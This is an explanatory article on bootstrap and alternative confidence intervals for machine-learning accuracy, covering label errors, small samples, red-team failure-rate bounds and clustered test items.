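# Bootstrap confidence intervals for accuracy measured on a validation set: what resampling can and cannot show about the error

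## What a bootstrap interval for accuracy measures

A validation set is a collection of items with known answers that developers keep out of a machine-learning model's training and use afterwards to measure its accuracy, the share of items it answers correctly. The items may be photographs labelled with the object they show, patient records with a diagnosis, or exam questions with an answer key. Test sets and benchmarks are also validation sets in this sense when someone uses them to measure accuracy.

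People usually measure accuracy on a validation set to estimate accuracy on a larger population of items, such as the scans a hospital will take next year or all questions of a certain kind that a language model might be asked, most of which nobody has written yet. A different sample of items would have given a somewhat different figure, so careful evaluators put an interval around it, and many compute that interval with the bootstrap.

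The bootstrap estimates how much a statistic would vary across new samples collected the same way as the original data. It does this by recomputing the statistic on many random samples drawn from that data. It cannot detect errors that all of the new samples would share, including some of the largest errors in measured accuracy.

### The procedure

With unlimited money, an analyst could measure the variation directly: collect a thousand validation sets from the population, score the model on each and look at the spread. In practice there is one set. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, proposed to let the observed sample stand in for the population and to draw the new samples from it. For the accuracy of a model the steps are these:

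1. Freeze the model. Nobody retrains or adjusts it from here on.
2. Score it once on the n validation items and keep the n marks, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their mean is the observed accuracy.
3. Draw n marks at random from that list, with replacement, so that some items enter several times and others (about 37% of them, in a typical draw) not at all.
4. Compute the accuracy of this resample.
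5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 B times, where B is usually somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000.
6. Sort the B accuracies and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

The range between those two values is the percentile interval. With 1,000 resamples, its ends are the 25th and 975th values in ascending order, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The model runs only once. *Confidence Intervals for Performance Metrics*, a guide to the tidymodels packages for the statistics language R, describes the same approach, in which the software resamples the stored predictions and never refits the model.

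A model that answers 430 of 500 items correctly has an observed accuracy of 86%. One resample might contain 437 correct answers and the next 421. After several thousand resamples, the accuracies form a bell-shaped distribution around 86%, with a standard deviation of about 1.55 percentage points. This standard deviation is the bootstrap estimate of the standard error, which is the standard deviation of accuracy across many real validation sets of 500 items. The middle 95% of the resampled accuracies runs from about 83% to 89%.

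The estimate uses resamples from a population with an accuracy of 86%, but the real population may have a different accuracy. At this sample size, such a difference has little effect on the estimate. If the population accuracy were 84%, the true standard error would be 1.64 points.

### What the 95% refers to

Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value. If a thousand teams each drew their own 500 items from the same population, scored the same frozen model and computed a 95% interval, the intervals would differ, but about 950 of them should contain the population accuracy. Coverage can depend on the true value, so a method may do well when the accuracy is 86% and badly when it is 99%. For that reason, *On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size* (2024) defines an interval's confidence level as the lowest coverage over all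 possible true values.

So the 95% describes the method rather than the one interval from 83% to 89%, which either contains the population accuracy or does not. The population accuracy is a fixed number without a probability distribution, as Berrar points out in *Introduction to the Non-Parametric Bootstrap* (2024), and the randomness comes from drawing the sample. A second validation set of 500 would have its own sampling error, so its accuracy would fall inside the first set's interval only about five times in six, not 95% of the time.

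The bootstrap in the six steps above estimates uncertainty about accuracy on a wider population of questions, not only those in the validation set. NIST's *New Report*, an announcement that the US standards agency published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The usual interval accounts for the selection of questions, so it is valid for generalized accuracy. It is too wide for benchmark accuracy, where the only uncertainty comes from variation in a model's answers to the same question. The same data can therefore show a reliable difference between two language models on a given benchmark without establishing which is better on questions of that type.

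### A familiar formula, and where simulation earns its keep

For plain accuracy nobody needs the simulation. Each draw in step 3 picks a right mark with probability 430/500, and the draws are independent of one another. The number K of right marks in a resample therefore follows exactly the binomial distribution with parameters n and p̂, where p̂ is the observed accuracy:

P(K = k) = C(n, k) · p̂^k · (1 − p̂)^(n − k)

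C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The resampled accuracy K/n therefore has mean p̂ and variance p̂(1 − p̂)/n. In the example, the standard error is √(0.86 × 0.14 / 500) = 0.0155, the same 1.55 points. Efron worked through this case in 1979 as the simplest example of the method and noted that the variance was already well known. The textbook interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of 86%, is 83.0% to 89.0%, and the percentile interval agrees with it to within a fraction of a point.

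The bootstrap is useful for statistics that have no such formula, such as the F1 score, which is common where the cases of interest are rare. F1 is the harmonic mean of two proportions, the share of a model's alarms that are genuine and the share of genuine cases for which it raises an alarm. The two proportions vary together from sample to sample. The procedure is the same as for accuracy, except that the analyst computes F1 on the resample in step 4 and must keep the predictions and the correct answers in step 2, since right-or-wrong marks are not enough. The tidymodels guide gives an example with predicted delivery times for restaurant orders, measured by root mean squared error. There, 2,000 resamples of the validation predictions gave a 90% interval of 2.11 to 2.29 around an estimate of 2.19.

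Raising B makes the result more stable but adds no data. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, recommends 10,000 resamples for routine work, so that two people who analyse the same data don't reach different answers because of their random numbers. He calculates that it takes about 15,000 to be 95% sure that the simulated cut-off, meant to leave 2.5% in the tail, leaves between 2.25% and 2.75%. More resamples only bring the simulation closer to the exact bootstrap distribution, which for accuracy is the binomial above. In the running example, going from 1,000 resamples to 100,000 cuts the simulation error in the average resampled accuracy from 0.05 points to 0.005, but the standard error remains 1.55 points. To halve the standard error, the evaluators would have to label another 1,500 items.

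### Four parts of the error

Write Â for the reported accuracy and A for the accuracy that the user wants: the share of truly correct answers the chosen model would give on the target distribution, the population of inputs and correct answers that matters to the user. The gap between them is a sum of four parts:

Â − A = sampling error + optimism from selection + effect of wrong labels + effect of distribution shift

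Sampling error comes from having drawn these particular items from the population. The 500 items may have been slightly easier or harder than average. These errors average out over repeated samples, and their typical size shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of items in each sample.

Optimism arises when developers compare several models on the validation set and report the winner's score on the same items. The winner tends to owe its score partly to luck, so the score exceeds its population accuracy on average. If the developers settled on the model before anyone saw any validation results, the optimism is zero.

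The effect of wrong labels is the difference between the share of the model's answers that match the labels and the share that are correct, both measured over the whole population from which the validation items came. Distribution shift is any difference between that population and the target population. For example, a model validated on daytime photographs may have a very different accuracy on photographs taken at night.

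Optimism, wrong labels and distribution shift all cause bias, the part of an error that remains after averaging over repeated samples. A larger validation set reduces the optimism from choosing among a given number of models, but not the bias from wrong labels or distribution shift.

Resampling the marks measures sampling error but none of the biases. Each draw takes one of the n marks with equal probability, so the expected value of a draw, and of the average of n draws, is the mean of the marks, Â. The resampled accuracies therefore centre on the observed 86% whether the accuracy being estimated, A, is 86%, 90% or 60%, since A appears nowhere in the calculation. The standard bootstrap estimate of bias, which is the mean of the resampled values minus the observed value, is zero for accuracy apart from simulation noise. That zero is not evidence of an unbiased measurement, because it follows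 from a property of averages and would occur for any model.

For other statistics the bias estimate can be informative. Hesterberg bootstraps R-squared, a measure of how well a regression line fits, on artificial data with 100 observations. The observed value is 0.566 and the resamples average 0.585, which correctly indicates that R-squared tends to be too high. The bootstrap detects this bias because the analyst refits the regression to every resample, repeating the fitting that causes it. Resampling a fixed list of marks doesn't repeat the model selection, so it can't reveal any optimism that the selection caused.

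Hesterberg also shows the opposite case, a straight line fitted to plainly curved data. The line is in the wrong place for most of its length, but the bootstrap shows no bias, because the lines fitted to the resamples have the same error and scatter evenly around the original. A wrong answer key likewise affects every resample, so the bootstrap does not reveal the error it causes in the measured accuracy.

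### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose the key is wrong on 30 of the 500 items. Of these 30, the model answers 24 correctly but is marked wrong, matches the key's wrong answer on 2 and is marked correct, and gives some other wrong answer on 4. The number of truly correct answers is then 430 + 24 − 2 = 452, or 90.4%, which is above the whole interval from 83% to 89%. Resampling cannot reveal this, because the 26 faulty marks appear in the resamples at the same average rate as in the original list, 5.2%.

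With more data, the interval is less likely to contain the true accuracy. Suppose the same proportions hold throughout the population, so that accuracy scored against the key averages 86% while true accuracy is 90.4%. With validation sets of 500 items, the nominal 95% interval would contain 90.4% only about 17% of the time, when the sample happens to score high enough. With 2,000 items, it would almost never do so. With 50,000 items, the interval would run from about 85.7% to 86.3%, which is very precise but more than four points too low.

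Errors of this size occur in practice. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged suspicious items by comparing labels with model predictions, and five crowd workers then judged each item under review. An item counted as mislabelled if fewer than three of the five agreed with the given label. The estimated share of mislabelled items averaged at least 3.3% across the ten datasets. In the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, it was 5.8% (2,916 of 50,000 images). Both figures are lower bounds because nobody checked the items that the algorithm had not flagged.

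Wrong labels can also bias measured accuracy upwards. On the mislabelled ImageNet images, larger neural networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often, apparently because they had learned patterns in the labellers' mistakes as well as the objects. Correcting the labels still did not change the ranking of models on the full test sets.

In a more drastic case, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check the questions, reference answers and grading of six physics benchmarks. Some faults were in the grading software. On one problem about the tension in a rope around three balls, the model answered P/(3√6) and the key had (√6/18)P. The two expressions are equal, but the program gave no credit. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions in condensed matter theory, the average score of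 OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-Sol over four attempts rose from 61.0% to 87.2% after correction. With 50 independent questions, the standard error of the original score is at most 6.9 points, so a 95% interval would have run from 47.5% to 74.5% at the widest, far below the corrected score.

Not all of those 26 points come from marking errors. The physicists kept 49 of the 50 questions but changed the wording or answer key of 29, and adding a missing assumption makes a question partly new. For four of the other benchmarks, they audited only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. Removing flawed questions from that group raises the score, and nobody checked those benchmarks for wrong answer keys that the model had happened to match. CMT-Benchmark is the cleaner comparison because it used the same grader and nearly the same questions before and after the audit.

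*From Small to Large* (2026) reports a milder case, from an audit of a medical benchmark. An AI auditor checked the answer keys of 612 questions, and a second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, re-examined every objection. Removing questions on the basis of the 125 objections that survived raised all twelve models' scores by two to three points and barely changed their ranking. This audit was also lopsided, since it included only 60 of the questions that all twelve models had solved. Together with the ImageNet result, it suggests that errors in the key distort scores more than they distort comparisons between models, as long as the models get the same items wrong.

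To fix the problem in each case, somebody has to obtain better answers, either for all items or for a random sample of them. Statistical methods cannot recover those answers from the marks.

### One model, or the procedure that made it

Step 1 freezes the model, so the interval is about the accuracy of that one model. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* (Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two quantities that often share a name. The risk is the average error that one specific model, trained on specific data, will make on new data from the same distribution. The expected risk is the average error of all the models that the same training procedure would produce from different training sets of the same size. A clinic about to install a model needs to know that model's risk, while a researcher comparing two learning algorithms needs the expected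 risk.

A separate validation set gives an unbiased estimate of the frozen model's accuracy, and the bootstrap interval around that estimate applies only to that model. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) states that such intervals assume the system is fixed and is exactly the one that will be used. They don't account for how accuracy would vary with other training data or another random starting point. In every resample, the analyst has to refit any part of the system that was fitted to the validation data, such as a final adjustment of its probabilities.

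Learning about the training procedure requires training more than once. The usual method is cross-validation, which splits the data into several parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary linear regression, this method estimates the average error over other training sets better than it estimates the error of the model at hand. They also showed that the usual confidence intervals can have coverage far below the stated level. Each data point is used for both training and testing, so the errors in the different parts are correlated, and the usual variance formula doesn't account for this.

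An analyst can also bootstrap a cross-validation estimate, but each resample requires repeating the whole cycle of splitting and training. Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues (2023) note in *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* that a stable estimate often takes several hundred splits. A thousand resamples would then require training several hundred thousand models. They propose a statistical shortcut that needs far fewer. Most evaluators can't train a large language model even ten times, so in practice they report the accuracy of one frozen model.

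### What the interval takes for granted

The 95% confidence level of the interval from 83% to 89% is accurate only if the marks are numerous and varied enough to resemble the population. The 500 items here, 70 of them answered wrongly, meet this condition. The percentile interval fails with only 20 items. It also fails when the model makes no mistakes on the set, because the interval then shrinks to a single point.

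Step 3 also treats every mark as a separate draw. An interval computed this way is an independent-items interval, and it is common in current work. *Green Shielding* (2026), a study of medical uses of language models, draws 2,000 resamples from a pool in which each run of each question counts as one exchangeable observation. When several runs repeat one question, or several questions share one source text, their marks tend to agree, so the pool holds less information than the same number of independent marks would.

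The bootstrap interval assumes that the developers chose the model without using its validation results. If they chose it because it scored best on the validation set, that score tends to be too high, partly through luck, and so does the interval around it. In its delivery-time example, the guide compares 49 versions of the model on the validation data and keeps a separate test set for the final assessment.

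Finally, the validation items have to come from the population that the user cares about. Berrar's procedure starts by assuming that the data are a representative sample. If a hospital validates a model on its own archive and then sells it to a clinic with different scanners and patients, the hospital does not have a representative sample for the clinic, and adding more of its own scans does not change that.

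## Small validation sets and near-perfect scores

The bootstrap resamples the observed marks, so it can only reproduce errors that the model has already made. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 95% and the validation set has 30 items. The chance that the model answers all 30 correctly is 0.95^30, or about 21%. When it does, every resample is also perfect, and the percentile interval is the single point 100%. This interval excludes the true accuracy, so the method's coverage cannot exceed about 79%, however many resamples the analyst draws.

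A single error is enough to give a usable interval. With 29 of 30 correct, the percentile interval runs from 90% to 100%, which contains the true accuracy of 95%. The interval misses the true accuracy only when the model makes no errors or, in about one in 300 samples, six or more, so its exact coverage is 78%.

The chance of a perfect score depends more on the expected number of errors than on the number of items. At 95% accuracy, that chance stays above 5% for up to 58 items, and at 99% accuracy, for up to 298. With 500 items, a model that is right 99.8% of the time makes no errors in 37% of samples. The bootstrap interval from each of those samples contains only 100%, so coverage is at most 63%.

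The textbook formula has the same fault, because its standard error is zero when the observed accuracy p̂ is 100%. It gives the Wald interval, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. This interval can also include impossible values. For 29 correct answers out of 30, it runs from 90.2% to 103.1%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) computed 95% intervals for language models on the 15 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition. For some models, both the Wald and the bootstrap intervals had zero width.

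### Coverage in simulations

Researchers can measure coverage only if they know the true accuracy, so in practice they simulate the data. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin simulated samples of 10 to 250 independent items with true proportions of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, using 2,000 resamples for each bootstrap interval. The study is about text classifiers, where small samples are common even in large datasets. For example, recall is the share of genuine cases that a model finds, so it depends only on those cases, and there may be 20 of them among several hundred labelled texts.

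With a true proportion of 0.95 and 20 items, the Wald and percentile intervals each covered the true value in 66% of samples. With 10 items, coverage was 40% for Wald and 38% for the percentile interval. Nearly all of the misses came from samples with perfect scores. A model with 95% accuracy answers all 10 items correctly in 60% of samples, so neither method could have covered the true value more than 40% of the time. With 20 items, the maximum is 64%, so the reported 66% includes a little simulation noise. When the percentile interval missed, its lower end was usually above the true value, so it overstated the model's accuracy.

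The problem was milder at less extreme accuracies. For true proportions between 0.5 and 0.7 and fewer than 50 items, the Wald interval often covered the true value about 92.5% of the time. Coverage also jumped up and down as items were added one at a time. A set of n items allows only n + 1 different scores, each with its own interval, and a small change in n can move the true value just outside the interval for a fairly likely score. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, had already found that this behaviour was more persistent than statisticians realised. They concluded that textbook rules for when the Wald interval is safe "cannot be trusted".

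A more elaborate bootstrap, the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval, only partly helps. It uses the same resamples as the percentile interval but adjusts which percentiles become its ends. One adjustment depends on the share of resampled values below the observed one, and the other on skewness, estimated by leaving out one item at a time. In Anglin's simulations, BCa coverage was reliable above 50 items for proportions below 0.9, but problems remained below 50 items at 0.9 and below 75 items at 0.95. Adjusting the percentiles doesn't help after a perfect score, because every percentile of the resamples is 100%.

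Bowyer and colleagues tested a wider range of accuracies, drawing 100 true values uniformly between 0 and 100%. For each value, they simulated 200 validation sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), and they ran the whole experiment five times. Even with 100 items, nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Percentile bootstrap intervals, computed from 10,000 resamples, also fell well short of 95% coverage on small sets.

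That 92.5% is an average over good, bad and mediocre models, and coverage is lower for very good ones. At 99% accuracy and 100 items, perfect samples alone limit coverage to 63%. Coverage falls further with smaller samples. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate computers, used real results to simulate three runs of each task configuration. Most agents' true success rates on a configuration were near 0 or 100%, so three failures or three successes were common, and the Wald interval covered the true rate only 25% of the time.

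### Intervals that keep their width

Several older methods avoid the collapse by considering true accuracies other than the observed one. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy p that lies within z standard errors of the observed p̂, where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The difference from Wald is that the standard error comes from the candidate p:

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² · p(1 − p)/n

Solving this inequality for p gives the two ends of the interval:

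[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For a perfect score, the lower end of the Wilson interval is n/(n + z²). At 95% confidence, a score of 30 out of 30 gives a lower end of 30/33.84, or 88.6%, and an upper end of 100%. A model with an accuracy of 90% would answer all 30 items correctly about 4% of the time, so a perfect score doesn't rule out an accuracy of 90%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. Its lower end is the accuracy at which a result at least as good as the observed one has a 2.5% probability. For 30 out of 30, solving p^30 = 0.025 gives a lower end of 88.4%. Coverage never falls below 95% if the items are independent, but the intervals are somewhat wider.

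Agresti and Coull's method is the easiest to do by hand. The analyst adds two right and two wrong answers to the data and computes a Wald interval from the new totals. Here the new totals are 32 right out of 34, and the interval runs from 86.2% to 102%, so the upper end has to be cut to 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson or a Bayesian interval. The Bayesian method starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible accuracies before anyone sees the data, and updates it with the results. They use a uniform prior, which treats all accuracies from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After S right answers out of N, the updated distribution is

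Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S)

and its middle 95% is the interval. For 30 out of 30 it runs from 88.8% to 99.9%. If one accepts the prior, the accuracy has a 95% probability of lying in that range, a statement that an ordinary confidence interval doesn't support.

The Bayesian interval had an advantage in the main experiment because the simulation drew its true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that served as the prior, which guarantees that the interval's average coverage equals the stated level. The additional runs are a fairer test. When the true accuracies clustered around 83%, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small sets, but this problem shrank as the sets grew. With accuracies fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%, the comparison came out much as before. The Wilson interval, which uses no prior and so had no such advantage, also performed well.

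The table compares the results for a perfect score on 30 items. Its last row is a modified bootstrap that the next part explains.

| Method | 95% interval for 30 out of 30 | What it relies on besides independent items |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 100% to 100% | a normal approximation at the observed accuracy |
| Percentile bootstrap | 100% to 100% | observed marks that resemble the population |
| Wilson | 88.6% to 100% | a normal approximation at each candidate accuracy |
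| Clopper-Pearson | 88.4% to 100% | nothing further |
| Agresti-Coull | 86.2% to 100% | a normal approximation after adding two right and two wrong answers |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 88.8% to 99.9% | the prior |
| Bootstrap with artificial answers | 90.6% to 100% | one added right answer and one added wrong answer |

For plain accuracy, the choice among the repaired methods matters much less than avoiding the methods in the first two rows. In Anglin's simulations, the Wilson interval's coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95%. Its lowest coverage was 89%, with 11 items and a true proportion of 0.95. Agresti-Coull's coverage never fell below 92.5%, and Anglin recommends it as the default. For small samples, Brown and colleagues preferred Wilson or a Bayesian interval with a slightly different prior, and for larger ones they preferred Agresti-Coull. Someone who needs guaranteed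 coverage, for example to meet a contractual accuracy requirement, should use Clopper-Pearson.

None of these methods requires more labels. They make up for the information missing from the marks by using the binomial model, which gives the probability of a perfect score at any given accuracy. This makes little difference on larger sets with many errors. For 430 correct out of 500, the Wilson interval is 82.7% to 88.8% and the Wald interval is 83.0% to 89.0%.

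### Artificial answers, and intervals for F1

Anglin also proposes a fix for the bootstrap itself. The analyst adds two artificial marks, one right and one wrong, to the observed ones, then draws resamples of n + 2 marks and takes percentiles as usual. For a score of 30 out of 30, the resamples come from a list of 31 right marks and one wrong mark. Some contain the wrong mark two or three times, so the interval runs from 90.6% to 100%.

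In the simulations, this interval covered the true value at least 95% of the time for practically every sample size and proportion, and it was no wider than BCa. Its misses were spread fairly evenly between the two sides, except at the smallest samples with a true proportion of 0.95, where it tended to be too low. Adding two right and two wrong answers overcorrected, and the upper end often fell below the true value. Adding one right and one wrong answer pulls the estimate towards 50%, though the pull is negligible with hundreds of real items. The uniform prior has a similar effect, since Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) also counts one extra success and one extra failure.

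Adding artificial items before resampling is more useful for F1 than for accuracy. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. For F1, the analyst adds four artificial items: one true positive, one false positive, one false negative and one true negative.

Anglin tested this on 1,000 simulated samples for each combination of settings, with genuine cases making up 10% of the population, precision and recall between 0.5 and 0.95, and 30 to 500 labelled texts. With 30 to 100 texts, the ordinary percentile interval rarely reached even 90% coverage, and with 100 to 300 it was often still below 95%. The version with artificial items almost always had 95% coverage. At this prevalence, a set of 100 texts contains only about ten genuine cases, so recall can depend on one or two of them.

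F1 also has analytic intervals, although the paper describes none as readily available. Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, use the fact that F1 depends on a single proportion. True negatives don't enter into F1 at all. Among the remaining items, let F* be the share that are true positives:

F* = TP / (TP + FP + FN), and F1 = 2F* / (1 + F*)

F1 rises whenever F* rises, so an analyst can compute a Wilson interval for F* and convert both ends to F1. In one example, a language model looked for suggestions in 833 posts from a software forum and produced 77 true positives, 44 false positives and 10 false negatives. F* is 77/(77 + 44 + 10), or 58.8%, with a Wilson interval from 50.2% to 66.8%. This converts to an F1 of 0.740, with an interval from 0.669 to 0.801.

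The simulations covered 18 conditions, with a million samples for each and 25 to 5,000 items per sample. On small sets, the Wilson-based intervals had coverage near 95%, while coverage for Wald intervals was well below that and Clopper-Pearson intervals were far too conservative. However, genuine cases made up 50% or 80% of the items, so the simulations don't directly test the setting where the bootstrap did worst, in which genuine cases are rare. The count that matters for the formula is TP + FP + FN, which can be small even when the full set is large.

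Bowyer and colleagues offer a Bayesian alternative that works for any score computed from the four counts. They add 1 to each count, use the totals as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution (the extension of the Beta distribution to several categories), and draw 2,000 sets of four proportions from it. They then compute F1 for each set and take the middle 95% of the values as the interval. In their simulations, this interval's coverage was close to the stated level, while the percentile bootstrap's was consistently too low.

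### What zero failures can establish

Small samples matter most when the failures are rare but serious. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that remains plausible at the 95% level:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which doctors know as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, used it to plan a group of 1,250 patients. If none had liver problems, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000 with 95% confidence.

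For 30 trials with no failures, the exact upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5%. This is lower than the 11.6% from the Clopper-Pearson interval because the rule of three puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, while a two-sided interval puts 2.5% on each. In either case, a percentile bootstrap would give a failure rate of exactly zero, with no uncertainty.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same calculation to red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke an AI model into harmful answers. The widely used AdvBench collection has 520 prompts. If none of them produces a harmful answer, the true rate on such prompts could still be as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. That rate might alarm a developer with millions of users.

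A clean result is stronger evidence against high failure rates than against low ones. A model that fails on 1% of prompts would pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass them all 59% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.01% would do so 95% of the time. For a less than 5% chance of a misleading clean result, testers need 299 prompts for a failure rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and nearly 30,000 for 0.01%. The largest of the eight test collections that Kaur examined has 2,100.

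The bound also applies only to failures that the testers would notice. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the search for harm was before interpreting a count of zero. If a grader recognises only half of all harmful answers, at random, then zero detected failures in n trials leaves true rates up to about 6/n plausible. If it never recognises a certain kind of harm, the count puts no limit on the rate of that harm, however large n is. As with a wrong answer key, neither the bootstrap nor an exact binomial interval can reveal the missed failures.

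### How many items to label

Evaluators can use these results before they collect any data. Anglin calculated how many independent items a 95% interval needs to reach a chosen half-width, the distance from its middle to either end. These are the numbers for the bootstrap with artificial answers:

| True proportion | Within 2.5 points | Within 5 points | Within 7.5 points | Within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
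| 0.70 | 1,282 | 320 | 140 | 78 |
| 0.80 | 978 | 243 | 107 | 60 |
| 0.90 | 547 | 138 | 62 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 297 | 78 | 38 | 23 |

The Agresti-Coull interval needs almost the same sample sizes at lower accuracies and somewhat larger ones at high accuracies. For a proportion of 0.95 and a half-width of 5 points, it needs a sample of 93 instead of 78. For recall, only genuine cases count towards the sample size. To measure a recall of 0.90 to within 5 points, evaluators need 138 genuine cases, so they need to label about 1,380 texts if one text in ten is genuine.

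For a model that is almost always right, the interval's half-width is a poor guide to choosing the size of a validation set. An interval of 95% plus or minus 2.5 points might be acceptable for sorting survey answers but useless for checking drug doses, where it matters whether the model makes one error in 40 or one in 13. Evaluators can plan better by starting from the highest failure rate they can tolerate. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than 1% of the time, they need 299 items with no failures, or 473 with one failure.

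They should also check that a good model is likely to pass. A model that fails on 0.5% of items, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 items without an error. The evaluators therefore need a larger set and a rule, fixed in advance, that allows a few failures.

Comparing two models takes even more data. Kaur calculates that a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%. Those 520 prompts are, however, more than enough to show that a model with no observed failures has a failure rate below 1%, provided that the prompts are independent trials.

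## Questions that share a source and tasks that are run repeatedly

If twenty of AdvBench's 520 prompts were rewordings of one request, they would not be independent trials. A model that refuses one rewording will probably refuse the others, so they provide less evidence than twenty unrelated prompts. Many validation sets contain groups like this. Reading tests include several questions about one passage, and programming benchmarks include many tasks from the same software project. A confidence interval computed as if these items were independent is usually too narrow.

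*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) showed how to correct for this in language-model evaluations with clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction raised the standard error of an Anthropic model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points, a factor of 3.05. On MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. It rose by only about 10% on RACE-H, another reading test, which has fewer questions per passage.

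### The design effect

The size of the correction depends on how many items share a source and how similar their marks are. Suppose a validation set has R sources with V items each. Every mark has variance σ², two marks from the same source have correlation ρ, and marks from different sources are uncorrelated. The sum of the V marks from one source then has variance Vσ² from the individual marks, plus V(V − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Adding up the R sources and dividing by the squared number of items gives the variance of the accuracy:

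Var(Â) = σ²/(RV) × [1 + (V − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance for independent items. The factor in brackets is the design effect, which survey statisticians have used since the 1960s to measure how much interviewing people in groups increases the variance. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. The correlation ρ is also the share of the marks' total variance that comes from differences between sources. The design effect rises from 1 when ρ is 0, where grouping does not increase the variance, to V when ρ is 1, where each source counts as a single item.

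For MGSM, the ratio of 1.88 corresponds to a design effect of 3.5. With ten versions of each question, this implies a ρ of about 0.28, and the 2,500 items give about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

### A hundred maths problems from ten templates

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, compared such calculations with the variation in real evaluation results. One of the benchmarks was GSM-Symbolic, which consists of school maths word problems made from templates, with many variants per template. Qiu had a small maths model answer 20 variants of each of 250 templates, 64 times per variant, and then drew small evaluations from the stored answers. The evaluations all had 100 problems, 16 attempts per problem and the same mix of difficulty, and differed only in the number of templates. Qiu used the score on the whole pool as the true value, and so could count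 how often the intervals contained it.

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, independent-items interval | Coverage, resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% | 85% |

On separate data, Qiu estimated the correlation within templates, ρ, at 0.74. For ten templates with ten variants each, the design effect is therefore 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, so the 100 problems give about as much precision as 13 independent ones. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 3.4 points. Multiplying this by √7.66, or 2.77, gives 9.4 points, close to the measured 9.2.

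The independent-items interval was about 13.5 points wide in all four designs because its formula ignores which template each mark came from. With ten templates, it extends only about 0.73 true standard deviations to each side of the score. A normally distributed estimate falls that close to the true value about 53% of the time, close to the measured coverage of 51%. An ordinary bootstrap has the same fault because it also pools all the marks.

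Writing more variants of the same templates barely helps. The variance formula can be rearranged as

Var(Â) = (σ²/R) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/V]

As V grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks toward zero but ρ remains. With ten templates, even an unlimited number of variants would only reduce the calculated standard error from 9.4 points to 9.2. The evaluators need more templates to reduce it further.

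### Resampling whole groups, or using a formula

The last column of the table comes from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related items instead of single items. Its steps are:

1. Label every item with its source.
2. Draw R sources with replacement from the R in the validation set.
3. Keep all the marks from each drawn source, and count them twice if the source came up twice.
4. Compute the accuracy of this resample.
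5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few thousand times and take percentiles as usual.

The analyst needs to know each item's source but doesn't have to estimate ρ, because marks from the same source stay together in every resample. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, offers this method for questions that share a passage and for repeated answers to one question.

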